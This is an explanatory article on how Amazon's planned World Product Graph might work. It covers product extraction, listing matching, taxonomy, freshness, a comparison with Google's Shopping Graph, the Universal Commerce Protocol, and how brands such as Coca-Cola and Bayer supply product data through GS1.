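Amazon has not published a design for the World Product Graph. The best guides to how it might work are the company's research papers, its earlier projects and outside tests of the same methods. According to a sentence from the internal document that The Jerusalem Post reprinted, the project "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites".

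### Amazon's earlier projects

Xin Luna Dong's team set out in 2017 to build a graph of all the world's products, but most of its early results were about films. *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*, the slides for Dong's talk, explains why other goods are harder. Film facts are already in databases such as IMDb, but no major source existed for detergent or printers. Sellers buried the facts in free text, and some supplied misleading data to gain an advantage. Too many new products arrived every day to check by hand.

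By 2020 Amazon had a working system for part of its own store. *AutoKnow* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2020) describes software that had collected more than a billion facts about over 30 million grocery, health, beauty and baby products. The software found new product types, identified which attributes apply to each type, extracted missing values from titles and descriptions, removed values that looked wrong, and merged synonyms.

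Amazon Science's blog post *Building product graphs automatically* reported that AutoKnow increased the number of facts in this part of the graph by almost 200% and identified product types with 87.7% accuracy. The research paper reports a very similar increase in the number of product types, which rose from about 6,700 to 19,000, or 2.9 times the original number. The blog post may have mistakenly applied the figure for product types to facts.

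AutoKnow also learned from Amazon's customer data, including searches, purchases, reviews and questions, which showed what people call a product and which attributes they care about. Amazon has no purchases or reviews for a printer it has never sold, so a world database would have much less of this evidence for the products it is meant to add.

Project Starfish, which Business Insider reported in July 2025, was an attempt to collect product information from outside Amazon's own store. According to Shopifreaks, the internal documents described using AI models to combine information from outside websites and images into "complete, correct, and consistent product information globally". Amazon expected to collect data from 200,000 brand websites that year and to gain $7.5 billion in extra sales. These forecasts don't show how many sites Starfish reached, but Fox News reported that Amazon had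 confirmed to Business Insider that Starfish already supported the "Buy for Me" button.

Small shops later found their products listed in Amazon's app without their consent. PPC Land's *Amazon AI scraping project creates unauthorized listings for small brands* attributes these listings to Starfish, but sellers and industry observers made that connection, not Amazon.

Amazon also sought a product manager to lead a "Catalog Product Graph" in an undated advertisement. The manager would decide how to record sizes and colors, compatible accessories, bundles, and changes between product generations. The job includes "capturing how brands organize and merchandize their products", wording very close to the sentence in the leaked document. The advertisement places the work in Amazon's core catalogue systems, and the World Product Graph also belongs to a catalogue unit. The two may well be the same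 project at different stages, although the advertisement is about Amazon's own selection and doesn't mention goods that Amazon does not sell.

Amazon does not appear to have explained how Starfish relates to the World Product Graph. The two are probably connected, since they have nearly the same aim and both involve crawling. According to reports, Starfish mostly fills in and corrects facts about single products, while the leaked document focuses on the relations between products. Starfish might collect the facts that the new graph connects, or the World Product Graph could be a new name for a larger version of Starfish.

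### Finding the product pages

Amazon's catalogue already lists many brands, and a crawler could start from their websites. On each site, it has to tell product pages apart from help pages, blog posts and store finders.

Shops often make product data easy to collect by adding machine-readable labels to their web pages. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build large databases of facts, reports that "Product" is the most widely used class in such labels. A crawler can use the label to identify a product page, and can often read the name and price directly. But the labels contain only what the shop chose to include, and a shop that sells ink has little reason to list every printer the ink fits.

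The usual failures are duplicates and gaps. One printer can have a dozen addresses on the same site, one for each color or sale campaign, and a discontinued model may stay online for years. Gaps are harder to notice because nobody has a complete list of the world's products. Amazon could estimate how many products are missing by taking a random sample from another source, such as barcodes on shop shelves, and counting how many are in the database. This estimate would change quickly, since Dong and colleagues put the number of new products at millions per day.

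### Extracting the facts

Once a crawler has a page, software must work out which words are the product's name, its price and other details, such as a printer cartridge's page yield. Amazon's early method learned each site's layout from facts Amazon already had. For films already in a database, the software found their pages on a site and located the known director's name on each. It then read the same place on pages about films that were not in the database. Dong's slides report that this produced 1.25 million facts from 33 film websites, 90% of them correct.

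The same approach could work for printers. Amazon knows the width of the printers it stocks, so its software could learn where a shop displays the width and then read the width of printers Amazon has never sold. But results vary a lot between sites. In a preliminary test of a harder version, with no fixed list of attributes to look for, precision was 100% on one sports website and 20% on another.

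Many facts appear only in sentences or titles. Dong and colleagues trained a model to extract these by labeling each word. In "Ben & Jerry's black cherry cheesecake ice cream", it marks "black cherry cheesecake" as the flavor and "ice cream" as the type. Across 4,000 types of groceries, about 71% of the flavors it extracted were right, and it found 58% of the flavors present. The full system did much better on attributes with few possible values, reaching an average precision of 95% in eight cases.

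Language models need less of this training because they can read an unfamiliar page and fill in a form. Amazon already uses them this way for its own listings. HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants* describes an Amazon system that handles more than 50 attributes. It also describes mistakes that language models can make in this system, such as taking the "capacity" of a knife block to be its dimensions instead of its number of slots, or reading the brand name "Fit Wear" as a description of style. Such errors are hard to catch automatically because the wrong value looks reasonable.

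A form also needs the right fields. *OA-Mine*, a paper on Amazon's research site, describes a method that starts from a few example values and searches product titles for new attributes and new values. The method might show that Amazon needs a field for whether a magnet leaves residue, but only if enough sellers mention residue in their titles.

Pictures contain facts that the text leaves out, such as the ingredients on a packet or the ports on the back of a printer. In 2020 Amazon Science listed the use of images among its unfinished work on AutoKnow, and Starfish was reported to use them five years later. Pictures can also mislead a model. If a photograph shows a printer with a paper tray that the shop sells separately, the model could record the tray as included.

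### Matching listings to products

Product matching is the step where the size of the database causes the most trouble. The numbers in this example are invented and rounded. Suppose Amazon has 600 million catalogue entries and crawls 1 billion listings from other shops. Comparing every listing with every entry would take

1 billion × 600 million = 6 × 10¹⁷ comparisons.

A computer that made a billion comparisons per second would need 19 years to compare every pair. Matching systems therefore start with a fast filter, called blocking, that picks a few plausible candidates for each listing. If the filter keeps 50 candidates per listing, 5 × 10¹⁰ pairs remain, which a slower, more accurate program can check. Suppose that program accepts one match for each outside listing, 1 billion in all, and 99% of them are right. The database then contains 10 million wrong matches. Correcting them at one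 minute each would take a person about 83 working years, not counting the time needed to find them.

Two kinds of filter are common. One looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. It is fast and distinguishes "128GB" from "256GB", but it can miss that "PS5" and "PlayStation 5" are the same console. The other uses a language model to turn each listing into a list of numbers, so that listings with similar meanings get similar numbers. It handles synonyms well, but tends to give Cartridge 40 and Cartridge 40XL nearly identical numbers. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, found that combining the two kept the largest or nearly the largest share of true matches in every test.

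If the filter drops a true match, that match is lost, because the careful program in the second step never checks the pair. Keeping more candidates preserves more true matches but slows the second step. On listings from Amazon and Google, going from 10 candidates to 30 raised the share of true matches kept from 84% to 88%, but the second step took more than twice as long.

Karapiperis and colleagues then tested the whole process with general models that they had not trained for the task. The table gives the best result on five of their datasets. Recall is the share of true matches that the system found. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.

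| Data | Size | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two electronics shops (Abt and Buy) | 1,082 × 1,093 | 83% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Everyday goods, cleaned data | 1,491 × 1,466 | 86% | 79% | 0.82 |
| Everyday goods, noisy data | 12,023 × 12,023 | 58% | 78% | 0.67 |
| Amazon and Walmart | 2,555 × 22,075 | 35% | 81% | 0.49 |
| Over 3,000 online shops | 100,000 × 2,000,000 | 11% | 70% | 0.19 |

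The last row is closest to Amazon's problem and has by far the worst results. Its dataset has many different products with nearly identical descriptions. The researchers also used a smaller model instead of large language models in that test because of the cost. At the 58% precision for noisy everyday goods, 1 billion accepted matches would include about 420 million errors.

Amazon should be able to do better than this. Many listings have barcode numbers, so products can be matched by looking up the number. The test on everyday goods gave the models only product names, while a crawler would also have specifications and pictures. Amazon can also train models on its own data. Dong's slides report 98% precision and 95% recall for matching Amazon's films with IMDb's, using 200,000 labelled examples. But films are easier to match than ink cartridges, because a title, a director and a year identify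 nearly all of them.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than accuracy for a company with its own data centers. In the test on noisy everyday goods, the language model Gemma judged roughly six pairs per second on one modest graphics chip. At that speed, the 5 × 10¹⁰ pairs in the example would take about 275 years on one chip, or 100 days on a thousand. The smaller model that handled the largest dataset judged around 300 pairs per second, so a thousand chips could finish in about two days.

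Another method uses a language model once per listing instead of once per pair. The model rewrites a listing such as "Sammy Galaxy S-Twenty Two Ultra, Black, 256 Gigs" in a standard form, and ordinary word search then finds other listings in the same form. With this method, Karapiperis and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.43 on the Amazon and Google listings in under four seconds, after about five minutes of rewriting. Having Gemma judge every candidate pair scored 0.53 and took about 45 minutes. The model may invent a specification while rewriting, and that error then stays in the index and affects every later search.

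Bigger models do not reliably fix these errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained matchers 1,215 times, varying the size and type of model across nine datasets. Larger models sometimes did worse because they relied more on shortcuts that worked in the training data but failed elsewhere. Matchers that write out their answer as text performed best on unfamiliar data, which matters for a database that keeps adding new shops. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model first collects reasons for and against a match, for example that two Panasonic products share a brand but one is a camera and the other a phone, and then decides.

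The example above assumes that every outside listing has a match in Amazon's catalogue, but the purpose of the plan is to include products that don't. If 400 million listings have no match, Amazon must compare them with one another to identify which describe the same product. That adds another 8 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs before filtering.

Second, wrong matches can spread. Suppose Shop D's title reads "Black ink 40/40XL" and the matcher links the listing to both cartridges. If the database treats everything matched to the same listing as one product, the two cartridges merge into one record. That record now shows Printer 200 as compatible, so a Printer 200 owner who buys the cheap listing from Shop B gets ink that doesn't work. A missed match does less harm, since it only leaves a duplicate record and perhaps hides a lower price. Amazon would have good reason to accept only matches it is very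 sure of, even if that leaves many duplicates.

### Placing products in a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a tree of product types, in which ice cream might come under frozen food and frozen food under groceries. The type determines which attributes a product should have. If the software files an ink cartridge under art supplies, it may look for a drying time instead of the printers the ink fits.

AutoKnow found candidate product types in titles and searches, then used customer behavior to decide where each belonged in the tree. The 87.7% accuracy figure comes from paid online workers who checked 300 products in each of the four areas. Accuracy ranged from 82% in beauty to 94% in groceries. The system did worse at choosing the exact parent for a new type, scoring 62.5 out of 100, compared with 84.2 when any correct ancestor counted.

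Some errors come from the tree itself. Dong and colleagues point out that a hunting knife belongs under both knives and hunting equipment, but a tree allows only one parent. Product types also overlap, so the same swimsuit can be both fashion swimwear and two-piece swimwear. Every shop and brand handles these cases differently. If Amazon learns how brands organize their products, it will get thousands of conflicting trees and have to map them all to its own.

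A current language model can probably name the type of most products from the title. Keeping a billion such choices consistent is harder, because a model may file one cartridge under "printer ink" and an identical one under "ink cartridges". AutoKnow dealt with this by merging synonyms, and was right more than 90% of the time on the two attributes its developers checked. Whether two terms are synonyms depends on the shopper, though. The AutoKnow paper gives "lite" and "low sugar" as an example of synonyms, but the difference might well matter to a shopper with diabetes.

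### Finding relations between products

The leaked document emphasizes relations between products most, but AutoKnow, Amazon's published system, links products to attribute values, such as a flavor or a brand, and not to each other. Its "relation discovery" step only decides which attributes apply to a product type. AutoKnow could therefore record that Cartridge 40XL is black, but not that it is linked to Printer 200.

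Brand websites are a good source for such links, which may be why the plan depends on them. When a page lets the visitor choose between black and white, the two versions are probably variants of one product. A list headed "compatible printers" gives the accessory links directly, and a notice that a newer model has replaced this one identifies the successor. Software can learn to recognize these patterns, and a language model can extract links that appear only in sentences.

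Product variants complicate the database because shops differ on what counts as one product. Karapiperis and colleagues found that one shop may list a product once while another lists each color or bundle separately. Merging these entries makes it easy to combine reviews but can hide price differences, such as when the white version of a printer costs $10 more. A database could avoid this by keeping a record for each version and linking those records to a shared parent record.

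Amazon could also infer relations from what people buy together. This works for recommendations but poorly for compatibility. In an article about Dong's project, Amazon gave the example that people who buy organic pet food might be more likely to want a Fitbit, which doesn't mean that the two products work together. Even if customers often buy a printer and a cartridge together, many of them might have bought the wrong ink and returned it. Returns data could reveal some of these mistakes, but only for goods that Amazon sells.

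Mistakes about which product succeeded another are less dangerous but easy to make. A higher model number can mean a newer printer, a larger one or a more expensive one. If the maker doesn't say which, release dates and specifications may support a guess, and the database should label the link as a guess.

### Settling conflicts between sources

Amazon's simplest published method for settling disagreements between sources was to trust the more reliable source. In an example from the same article, a personal blog dates the film *Forrest Gump* to 1993 and IMDb dates it to 1994, so the software uses IMDb's date.

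Most products have no equivalent of IMDb, the film database. A printer's maker is the obvious authority on its width, but has an incentive to overstate how many pages a cartridge will print and may not know a shop's current price. The database's builders therefore have to judge each source's reliability separately for each attribute. They also can't safely accept the most common value, because ten shops that copied their specifications from the same faulty file would outnumber a careful reviewer who measured the printer.

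AutoKnow instead checked whether a value made sense given the rest of the listing. This catches a shirt whose color is "100% Cotton" or a box of chocolates whose flavor is "1 lb. box". It doesn't catch a false value that fits the description, such as a wrong but plausible page yield. Limiting false alarms also meant missing many nonsense values. When the developers set the system so that 90% of the values it flagged were wrong, it found only 26% of the wrong flavors in their test.

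The production system removed about 1.77 million values for two attributes. If its precision was 90% throughout, around 177,000 of those values had been correct. Among the text attributes that Dong and colleagues tested, 21% of values were still missing or wrong after all the cleaning in the best case, and over 90% in the worst. The worst cases were in baby products, where the original data was very poor. *Machine Knowledge* sets a target of under 5% errors, or even under 1%, for a database of near-human quality. AutoKnow was still a long way from that target in 2020, although its figures include missing values and the target covers only wrong ones.

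Newer language models could narrow the gap by reading both sources and looking for the reason they disagree. One page might describe last year's version of the product, or give the width with the paper tray open. If a model finds no explanation, the safest option is to keep both values and their sources.

### Keeping prices and stock current

A product database has to keep up with prices, which can change overnight, unlike fixed attributes such as a printer's width. Dong already called freshness "a big challenge" in slides from 2017, and it would be harder to maintain in a world database because Amazon doesn't control other shops' prices.

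Checking 1 billion listings once a day takes about 11,600 page visits per second, and checking them once an hour takes about 278,000. Even daily visits leave some prices out of date. Suppose each price changes at random times, once every ten days on average, and never returns to an earlier value. If *x* is the time between visits divided by ten days, the average share of stored prices that are wrong is 1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/*x*. That is about 5% with daily visits and 28% with weekly ones.

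A crawler can keep its data fresher by learning which pages change often. It might check television pages several times a day in the week of Black Friday and the page for a slow-selling cartridge once a month. Product feeds would be fresher still, but a shop that competes with Amazon may not want to send one.

Amazon could also store only the facts that change slowly and look up the rest when somebody asks. For the ink question, the database would identify Cartridge 40XL and the shops that carry it, and software would then open only those shops' pages to read the price and stock. This needs far fewer visits and gives fresher answers, but it makes the shopper wait and fails if a shop blocks Amazon's software at that moment.

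## How does the plan compare with Google's Shopping Graph?

Google already runs a database much like the one Amazon plans. The Shopping Graph stores product listings from shops across the web, and Google uses it in Search and in its AI products. According to Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, the Shopping Graph has supplied product information since 2021. If Amazon kept to the October 2027 date in the leaked draft, it would start about six years after Google.

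### What the Shopping Graph holds

The Shopping Graph covers products and their sellers, with details such as availability, reviews, materials, colors and sizes. To keep the listings current, Google uses data that retailers send through its Merchant Center service and also collects what retailers and brands post on the web. *Explaining Google Merchant Center* (Rijo, 2026) describes the service as a free console where sellers submit data for paid Shopping adverts, free listings and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Google's *Working with merchants to give you more ways to shop* mentions data from brands as well as retailers, so some facts come straight from the manufacturer.

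That early post gave a total of 24 billion listings. Google's figure was 50 billion by May 2025, and a year later Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) put it at over 60 billion.

Google has also said that it refreshes more than 2 billion listings every hour, a figure it gave when the total was 50 billion. At that rate, refreshing every listing once would take about 25 hours, close to the daily visits in the earlier crawling example, though Google probably checks some listings far more often than others. Two billion an hour is about 556,000 a second, which would be a lot of web pages to open, but one file from a large retailer can update thousands of listings at once. Many of the updates therefore probably come from such product feeds, and Amazon would need a great many of them to match Google's pace.

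Shoppers see the results in several places. In AI Mode, someone comparing moisturizers gets a table that includes points from reviews, according to Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*. Google's Gemini app has similar features. The newest use, the Universal Cart, holds items from several shops, watches for price drops and reports when something is back in stock. Google announced it in May 2026, and Ganapathy (2026) reported in October in *An intelligent new shopping cart* that it was available in the US in Search and Gemini. Shoppers can pay inside the cart or move the items to the shop's own site. Either way, the shop or brand remains the merchant of record, the company legally responsible for the sale.

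Shoppers can see few products even when the database is large. *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents* (Rijo, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by Productrise that found 95% fewer products in AI Mode than in standard search. That may suit a shopper who wants three good suggestions, but it means most of the 60 billion listings have little chance of appearing in an AI answer. Amazon's assistant narrows its results in much the same way.

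### Why 60 billion listings are not 60 billion products

Google's example of a listing is one shade of a Clinique foundation sold at one Sephora store in New York. By that method, a foundation sold in 40 shades at each of a chain's 300 branches would produce 12,000 listings. Most shoppers would call it one product, and it would have 40 barcodes, one for each shade.

The number of distinct products in the Shopping Graph therefore depends on how many listings each product has. At an average of 20, Google would have 3 billion products, and at an average of 500 it would have 120 million. Google doesn't appear to have published either the average or the number of products, and it sometimes refers to listings as products. In a post for shoppers in India, Google (2026) described the graph as holding more than 50 billion "of the world's products".

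The World Product Graph reportedly aims to cover "virtually every item for sale", which is a goal about products. Google's 60 billion is a count of listings, so the two cannot be compared. If Amazon kept one record for each product and stored few shops' offers, it could cover every product in the world with far fewer records than Google has. Google's 60 billion listings could also leave out a product that no shop has ever put online.

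### The two side by side

In this table, "existing" describes something Amazon has today, whether or not it ever builds the World Product Graph.

| | Shopping Graph | World Product Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use since 2021 | Planned: a draft gives October 1, 2027 |
| Scope | Over 60 billion listings | Planned: virtually every product on sale. Existing: Amazon's own catalogue |
| Sources | Feeds from retailers and brands, and the open web | Planned: feeds and crawling. Existing: sellers' listings and some merchants' feeds |
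| Freshness | More than 2 billion listings an hour, when the total was 50 billion | Unknown |
| Relations between products | Accessories and substitutes, where merchants supply them | Planned: a main purpose of the database |
| Purchase and delivery data | Carts and payments made through Google; merchants handle delivery | Existing: orders, returns, reviews and deliveries for goods sold on Amazon. Unknown: the same for other goods |
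| How the company earns | Mainly adverts | Existing: sales, seller fees and adverts. Unknown: any income from the database itself |
| Who may use the data | Shoppers, through Google's products; Google Cloud also promotes it to retailers | Planned: shoppers on Amazon. Unknown: anyone else |

The leaked document focuses on relations between products, which Google has started to collect. In January 2026, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) announced dozens of new fields in Merchant Center, including compatible accessories, substitutes and answers to common product questions. Google planned to begin with a small group of retailers. A shop that sells Printer 200 could use these fields to tell Google that Cartridge 40XL fits it, and a magnet seller would now have a field for stating that the magnet leaves no residue.

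Google also says its Universal Cart will warn shoppers who add incompatible computer parts, even if the parts come from different shops. It has given no accuracy figures for these warnings, but if the cart works as described, Google already offers an early version of what Amazon promises for late 2027 in its draft.

As with any feed, the new fields are only as complete as merchants make them. Amazon hopes to learn the same relations from brands' websites, but Google could do the same and has been crawling those websites for years.

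### What each company has that the other lacks

Google's strongest advantage is that merchants want to be in its database. A shop that sends its products to Merchant Center may get customers from free listings, and a shop that already lets Google's crawler in for ordinary search results has little reason to block it now. Shops get less from newer crawlers. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026) cites a March 2026 industry report in which OpenAI's systems crawled retail sites 198 times for every visitor they sent. A shop might reasonably conclude that it was covering the server costs of those crawls and getting little in return.

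Amazon knows far more than Google about what happens after a purchase. If 300 people buy Cartridge 40 with Printer 200 and 200 of them return the cartridge, Amazon has good evidence that the two don't work together, even if the maker's file lists them as compatible. Reviews may confirm it. Amazon also knows whether an order arrived on the promised day. Google sees carts and payments that pass through its own products, but other companies ship the orders and handle the returns, so Google relies on them for much of this information.

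This advantage is smallest for goods Amazon has never sold, where it would matter most to the plan. The "Buy for Me" button gives Amazon some record of purchases from other shops. PPC Land reports that the button covers more than half a million products, which is a useful sample but far from everything on sale. For most of the products the World Product Graph would add, Amazon would start with the same kinds of evidence as Google, but less of it.

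### Would merchants help a competitor?

A shoe shop that sends its prices to Amazon might be informing a rival, a risk it doesn't face with Google, which sells few physical goods. Many merchants already accept that risk. Outside sellers give Amazon product data every day to sell on its marketplace, although Amazon's own retail business may stock the same goods.

On March 11, 2026, Amazon announced that merchants who sell elsewhere could send product feeds to Shop Direct, which directs customers to the merchant's own site, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). These feeds are the closest thing Amazon has today to Google's Merchant Center. PYMNTS's *Amazon Wants to Run Merchants’ Businesses Beyond Amazon* (2026) describes such moves as part of a wider effort by Amazon to serve merchants wherever the sale takes place.

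Whether a merchant should accept depends largely on how well known it already is. In two invented cases, every order earns the same profit. Shop C gets 2,000 orders a year for ink cartridges, and few people have heard of it. Amazon sends it 1,000 more, so it is worse off only if Amazon uses the data to take more than half of its existing orders. A national chain gets a million orders a year and is already familiar to most of Amazon's customers, so Amazon adds only 10,000. The chain is worse off if Amazon takes more than 1% of its existing orders.

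A large rival chain has good reason not to give Amazon a feed, even though refusing wouldn't hide its prices, which are on its website. A feed can also contain stock levels and other facts that the chain doesn't publish, and it saves Amazon the work of collecting the published ones.

Merchants also have grounds to worry about how Amazon would treat them. Some small shops found their goods on Amazon without agreeing to it. On August 31, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon over its advertising prices, and the FTC (2026) alleges deceptive and unfair practices. Amazon (2026) calls the suit misguided and says the average cost per click on its sponsored search adverts stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024. An advertiser who believes the allegations will probably read a new data agreement more carefully, even though the case isn't about product data.

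Google's terms also have drawbacks for merchants. Rijo (2026), in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons*, reports that shops cannot see the carts that shoppers save with Google, so they cannot email customers about forgotten ones. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, adds that Google has not disclosed what merchants pay or how it ranks the items. Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart still joined at launch. Walmart and Target are among Amazon's largest competitors, and they seem unlikely to send Amazon a continuous feed on similar terms.

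Amazon can therefore probably get many smaller merchants to cooperate, particularly those that want more customers than they can find by themselves. But the big retailers have data on a vast range of products and the most to lose by sharing it, so Amazon would have to crawl their sites or get the same facts from the brands.

### Amazon's use of Google Shopping adverts

Amazon was long one of the biggest buyers of Google Shopping adverts, the product pictures with prices that appear in search results and that Google sells by auction. On July 21, 2025, Amazon's US adverts had an impression share of 60% against the median competing retailer, meaning they appeared in roughly 60% of the auctions that retailer entered. Two days later the share was zero, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Left US Google Shopping A Year Ago & Never Came Back* (2026). Amazon left the auctions in Britain,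 Germany and more than a dozen other markets at the same time.

Within about a month, Amazon was back on Google Shopping in every market that the firm Smarter Ecommerce tracked except the US, where its share was still 0% in the second quarter of 2026. Digiday's headline, *Amazon reverses its Google Shopping retreat, making life harder for performance buyers*, is therefore accurate for the other markets but not for the US.

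Neither company has explained the decision. The advertising agency Tinuiti suggested that Amazon may have been testing whether the adverts brought in sales it would not have made anyway. Such a test needs a period without adverts, and Amazon had cut its US adverts sharply for a few weeks in May and June 2025 before restoring them. If Amazon found that most of those shoppers came to its site regardless, it might stay away. Cost targets or a dispute with Google could also explain the decision.

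A complete break with Google looks unlikely, because Amazon kept buying ordinary text adverts in Google's US search results and its pages still appear prominently in the unpaid results. The withdrawal shows only that Amazon could manage without one kind of advert in one country.

Google also coped with Amazon's departure. Tinuiti found that advertisers spent 14% more on Google Shopping in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before, while the average price of a click fell by 1%. Walmart, Temu and Shein filled part of the space Amazon had left. If Amazon hoped to gain bargaining power by leaving, it seems to have gained very little. The Shopping Graph is hard to weaken from outside because even its largest advertiser could be replaced.

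EMARKETER's *Amazon–Google rivalry heats up as Amazon reins in AI agents* described the withdrawal, along with Amazon's block on Google's shopping agent, as a sign that the two companies were moving toward open conflict. But Amazon later resumed the adverts abroad, and in 2026 it took a seat on the council for a technical standard that Google had launched.

### The Universal Commerce Protocol

That standard is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common set of rules for AI agents and shops to do business. Without a common standard, every agent needs a separate connection to every shop. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Explaining UCP* that 50 agents and 50 retailers would need 2,500 connections. With UCP, each agent and each retailer builds one integration, for a total of 100.

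If Shop C adopts it, the shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website that lists the features it supports, such as catalogue search, carts and checkout, and the payment services it accepts. An agent reads the file and identifies itself by pointing to a similar file of its own. The shop's software works out which features both support. The agent can then look up Cartridge 40XL, put it in a cart, apply a discount code and pay without having to find buttons on a page designed for people, and Shop C remains the seller.

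Google developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and launched it on January 11, 2026. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard and Best Buy. On April 24, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined its Tech Council, which reviews proposed changes to the standard.

Amazon's decision to join surprised observers because it had spent the previous months blocking outside AI crawlers. The announcement describes all members as driving adoption of the standard but contains no promise that Amazon will let other companies' agents buy from its store. PPC Land thinks Amazon joined to influence rules that may one day govern how agents deal with every retailer. This is a sensible reason to join, even if Amazon hopes the standard will matter less than its backers expect.

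OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol competes with UCP, so the same announcement is premature in describing the industry as converging on UCP as the single standard. Stripe now supports both. Rijo put the number of sites that had adopted UCP at 26 in September 2026. That number understates UCP's importance if Walmart and Target are among them, but it is very small next to the millions of merchants in the Shopping Graph. Google also controls the pace of adoption on its own pages. Rijo (2026), in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*, reports that US merchants can choose their checkout options there once Google has selected them.

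If UCP spreads, it could help Amazon with one of the hardest parts of its plan, keeping prices and stock levels current. Shops that support catalogue lookup could send this information to Amazon's software when a customer asks, so Amazon wouldn't have to crawl those pages every day. Amazon would still need a database to identify Cartridge 40XL as the right ink and Shop C as a shop worth querying. But every other agent could query Shop C too, and Google has already built the database an agent needs to find the right shops.

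## Why would Coca-Cola, Bayer and Procter and Gamble supply data?

Shops may have little reason to help Amazon catch up with Google, but manufacturers could have more. The internal document lists Coca-Cola and Bayer, among others, as contributors and mentions a summit with Procter & Gamble about a trial. The Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post names no other partners and gives no terms, so outsiders don't know whether Amazon pays for the data, which products and countries the deals cover, or whether the companies may send the same data to Google. None of the three appears to have commented on the project.

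The company names don't make it entirely clear what data Amazon would get. Independent bottlers fill and sell much of the world's Coca-Cola, so a deal with the parent company might not cover every local pack size. Bayer makes prescription medicines and farm chemicals as well as painkillers, and the document presumably refers to the painkillers.

The deals may also be less of a novelty than they sound, because large brands have been sending product data to Amazon for years.

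### How brands send data to shops

The barcode number on a packet is a Global Trade Item Number, part of a system run by GS1, a nonprofit standards body. A single packet, a carton of packets and a pallet of cartons each have their own number. The last digit is a check against typing errors. In the made-up number 9521234567899, multiplying the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives 121, and the final 9 brings the total to 130. If someone mistypes any one digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten and software can reject the number, but the other facts about the product have no such check.

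Companies share those facts through GS1's Global Data Synchronisation Network (GDSN). GS1's *How GDSN works* explains that each company joins a GS1-certified database service, called a data pool, and a central registry keeps track of the connections. When a maker changes a record, its trading partners' copies change too. Bayard (2024) put the network at over 70,000 companies and 43 million barcode numbers, mainly in consumer goods and healthcare. Some of those numbers probably belong to cartons and pallets, so the network is far from a complete list of products on sale.

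Amazon has used the network in the US, Germany and Spain since 2014, according to GS1 UK's *Amazon has joined the Global Data Synchronisation Network* (2020). It took 60 attributes from each record but concentrated on five: weight, length, width, height and the number of items in a carton. A warehouse needs these facts, but they are little help to a shopper choosing a painkiller.

In 2025 Amazon began asking suppliers for more product data. A letter to suppliers, which the forum manager CommunityJedi22 posted on a site run by the data company Syndigo, requests ingredients, allergens and packaging details. It calls the effort a top priority for Doug Herrington, who runs Amazon's stores business. The accompanying guide, also posted by CommunityJedi22, lists 85 attributes that Amazon had mapped to its own catalogue, though a support employee on the same page counted 58 that Amazon could receive.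 Amazon planned to add regulatory and consumer-facing facts in 2026.

According to the guide, suppliers' updates reach Amazon continuously, which is also how Reuters describes the planned contributions to the World Product Graph. In another similarity, Amazon accepts records for products it has not yet set up in its catalogue, so its systems can already hold facts about goods it doesn't sell. Coca-Cola and Bayer may have agreed to little more than sending their whole range through a similar channel, although no public evidence connects the supplier program to the leaked plan.

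A brand that has prepared a clean product record for Amazon can reuse most of it elsewhere. Forkast reports that Google's and OpenAI's shopping protocols both identify physical goods by barcode number. *Embracing AI-driven shopping* (Milburn, 2026) describes a service that sends merchants' catalogues to OpenAI and Google's Gemini, so merchants don't have to adapt the files whenever a platform changes its format.

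### From the maker's record to the product page

Take an imaginary packet of 100 low-dose aspirin tablets, each containing 81 mg. The same maker sells 325 mg tablets in a similar box.

| Stage | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's record | An employee copies the dose, ingredients and warnings from the label | The employee copies 325 mg from the other product |
| Data pool | The maker publishes the record to Amazon | The maker publishes the carton and forgets the packet |
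| Amazon's import | Software converts the network's fields into Amazon's | Amazon has no field for a warning, or reads 24 packets in a carton as 24 tablets in a packet |
| Product page | Amazon combines the record with facts from other submissions | An old value replaces a new one |
| Assistant's answer | A language model writes a reply from the page and the reviews | The model repeats a reviewer's advice about the dose |

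The old value can replace the new one because suppliers can also send facts through spreadsheets in Vendor Central, Amazon's website for companies that sell to it wholesale. According to Amazon's guide, if the two sources differ, Amazon uses whichever value arrived last. Suppose the maker starts using lactose in the tablets and publishes the new ingredients on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague opens last year's spreadsheet, corrects the carton weight and uploads the whole file. Amazon's copy no longer mentions lactose, even though the maker's own record is right.

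In 2025 Amazon kept network data off its product pages, so a mistake in that data would mostly have affected its warehouses. Once the same data feeds listings and an assistant, a mistake could reach a lactose-intolerant shopper.

Amazon could instead give the maker's record priority over everything else, but it would first have to know who speaks for the maker. *E-commerce for Humans and AI Agents* (2026), the program of a workshop that the web standards body W3C held with GS1 in September, includes a talk on this problem by Sven Böckelmann of Benelog. A web link can show where product data is, and a digital signature can show who signed it, but neither establishes that the signer has authority over the product's barcode number. A brand owner, a local distributor and a licensed manufacturer might all claim that authority.

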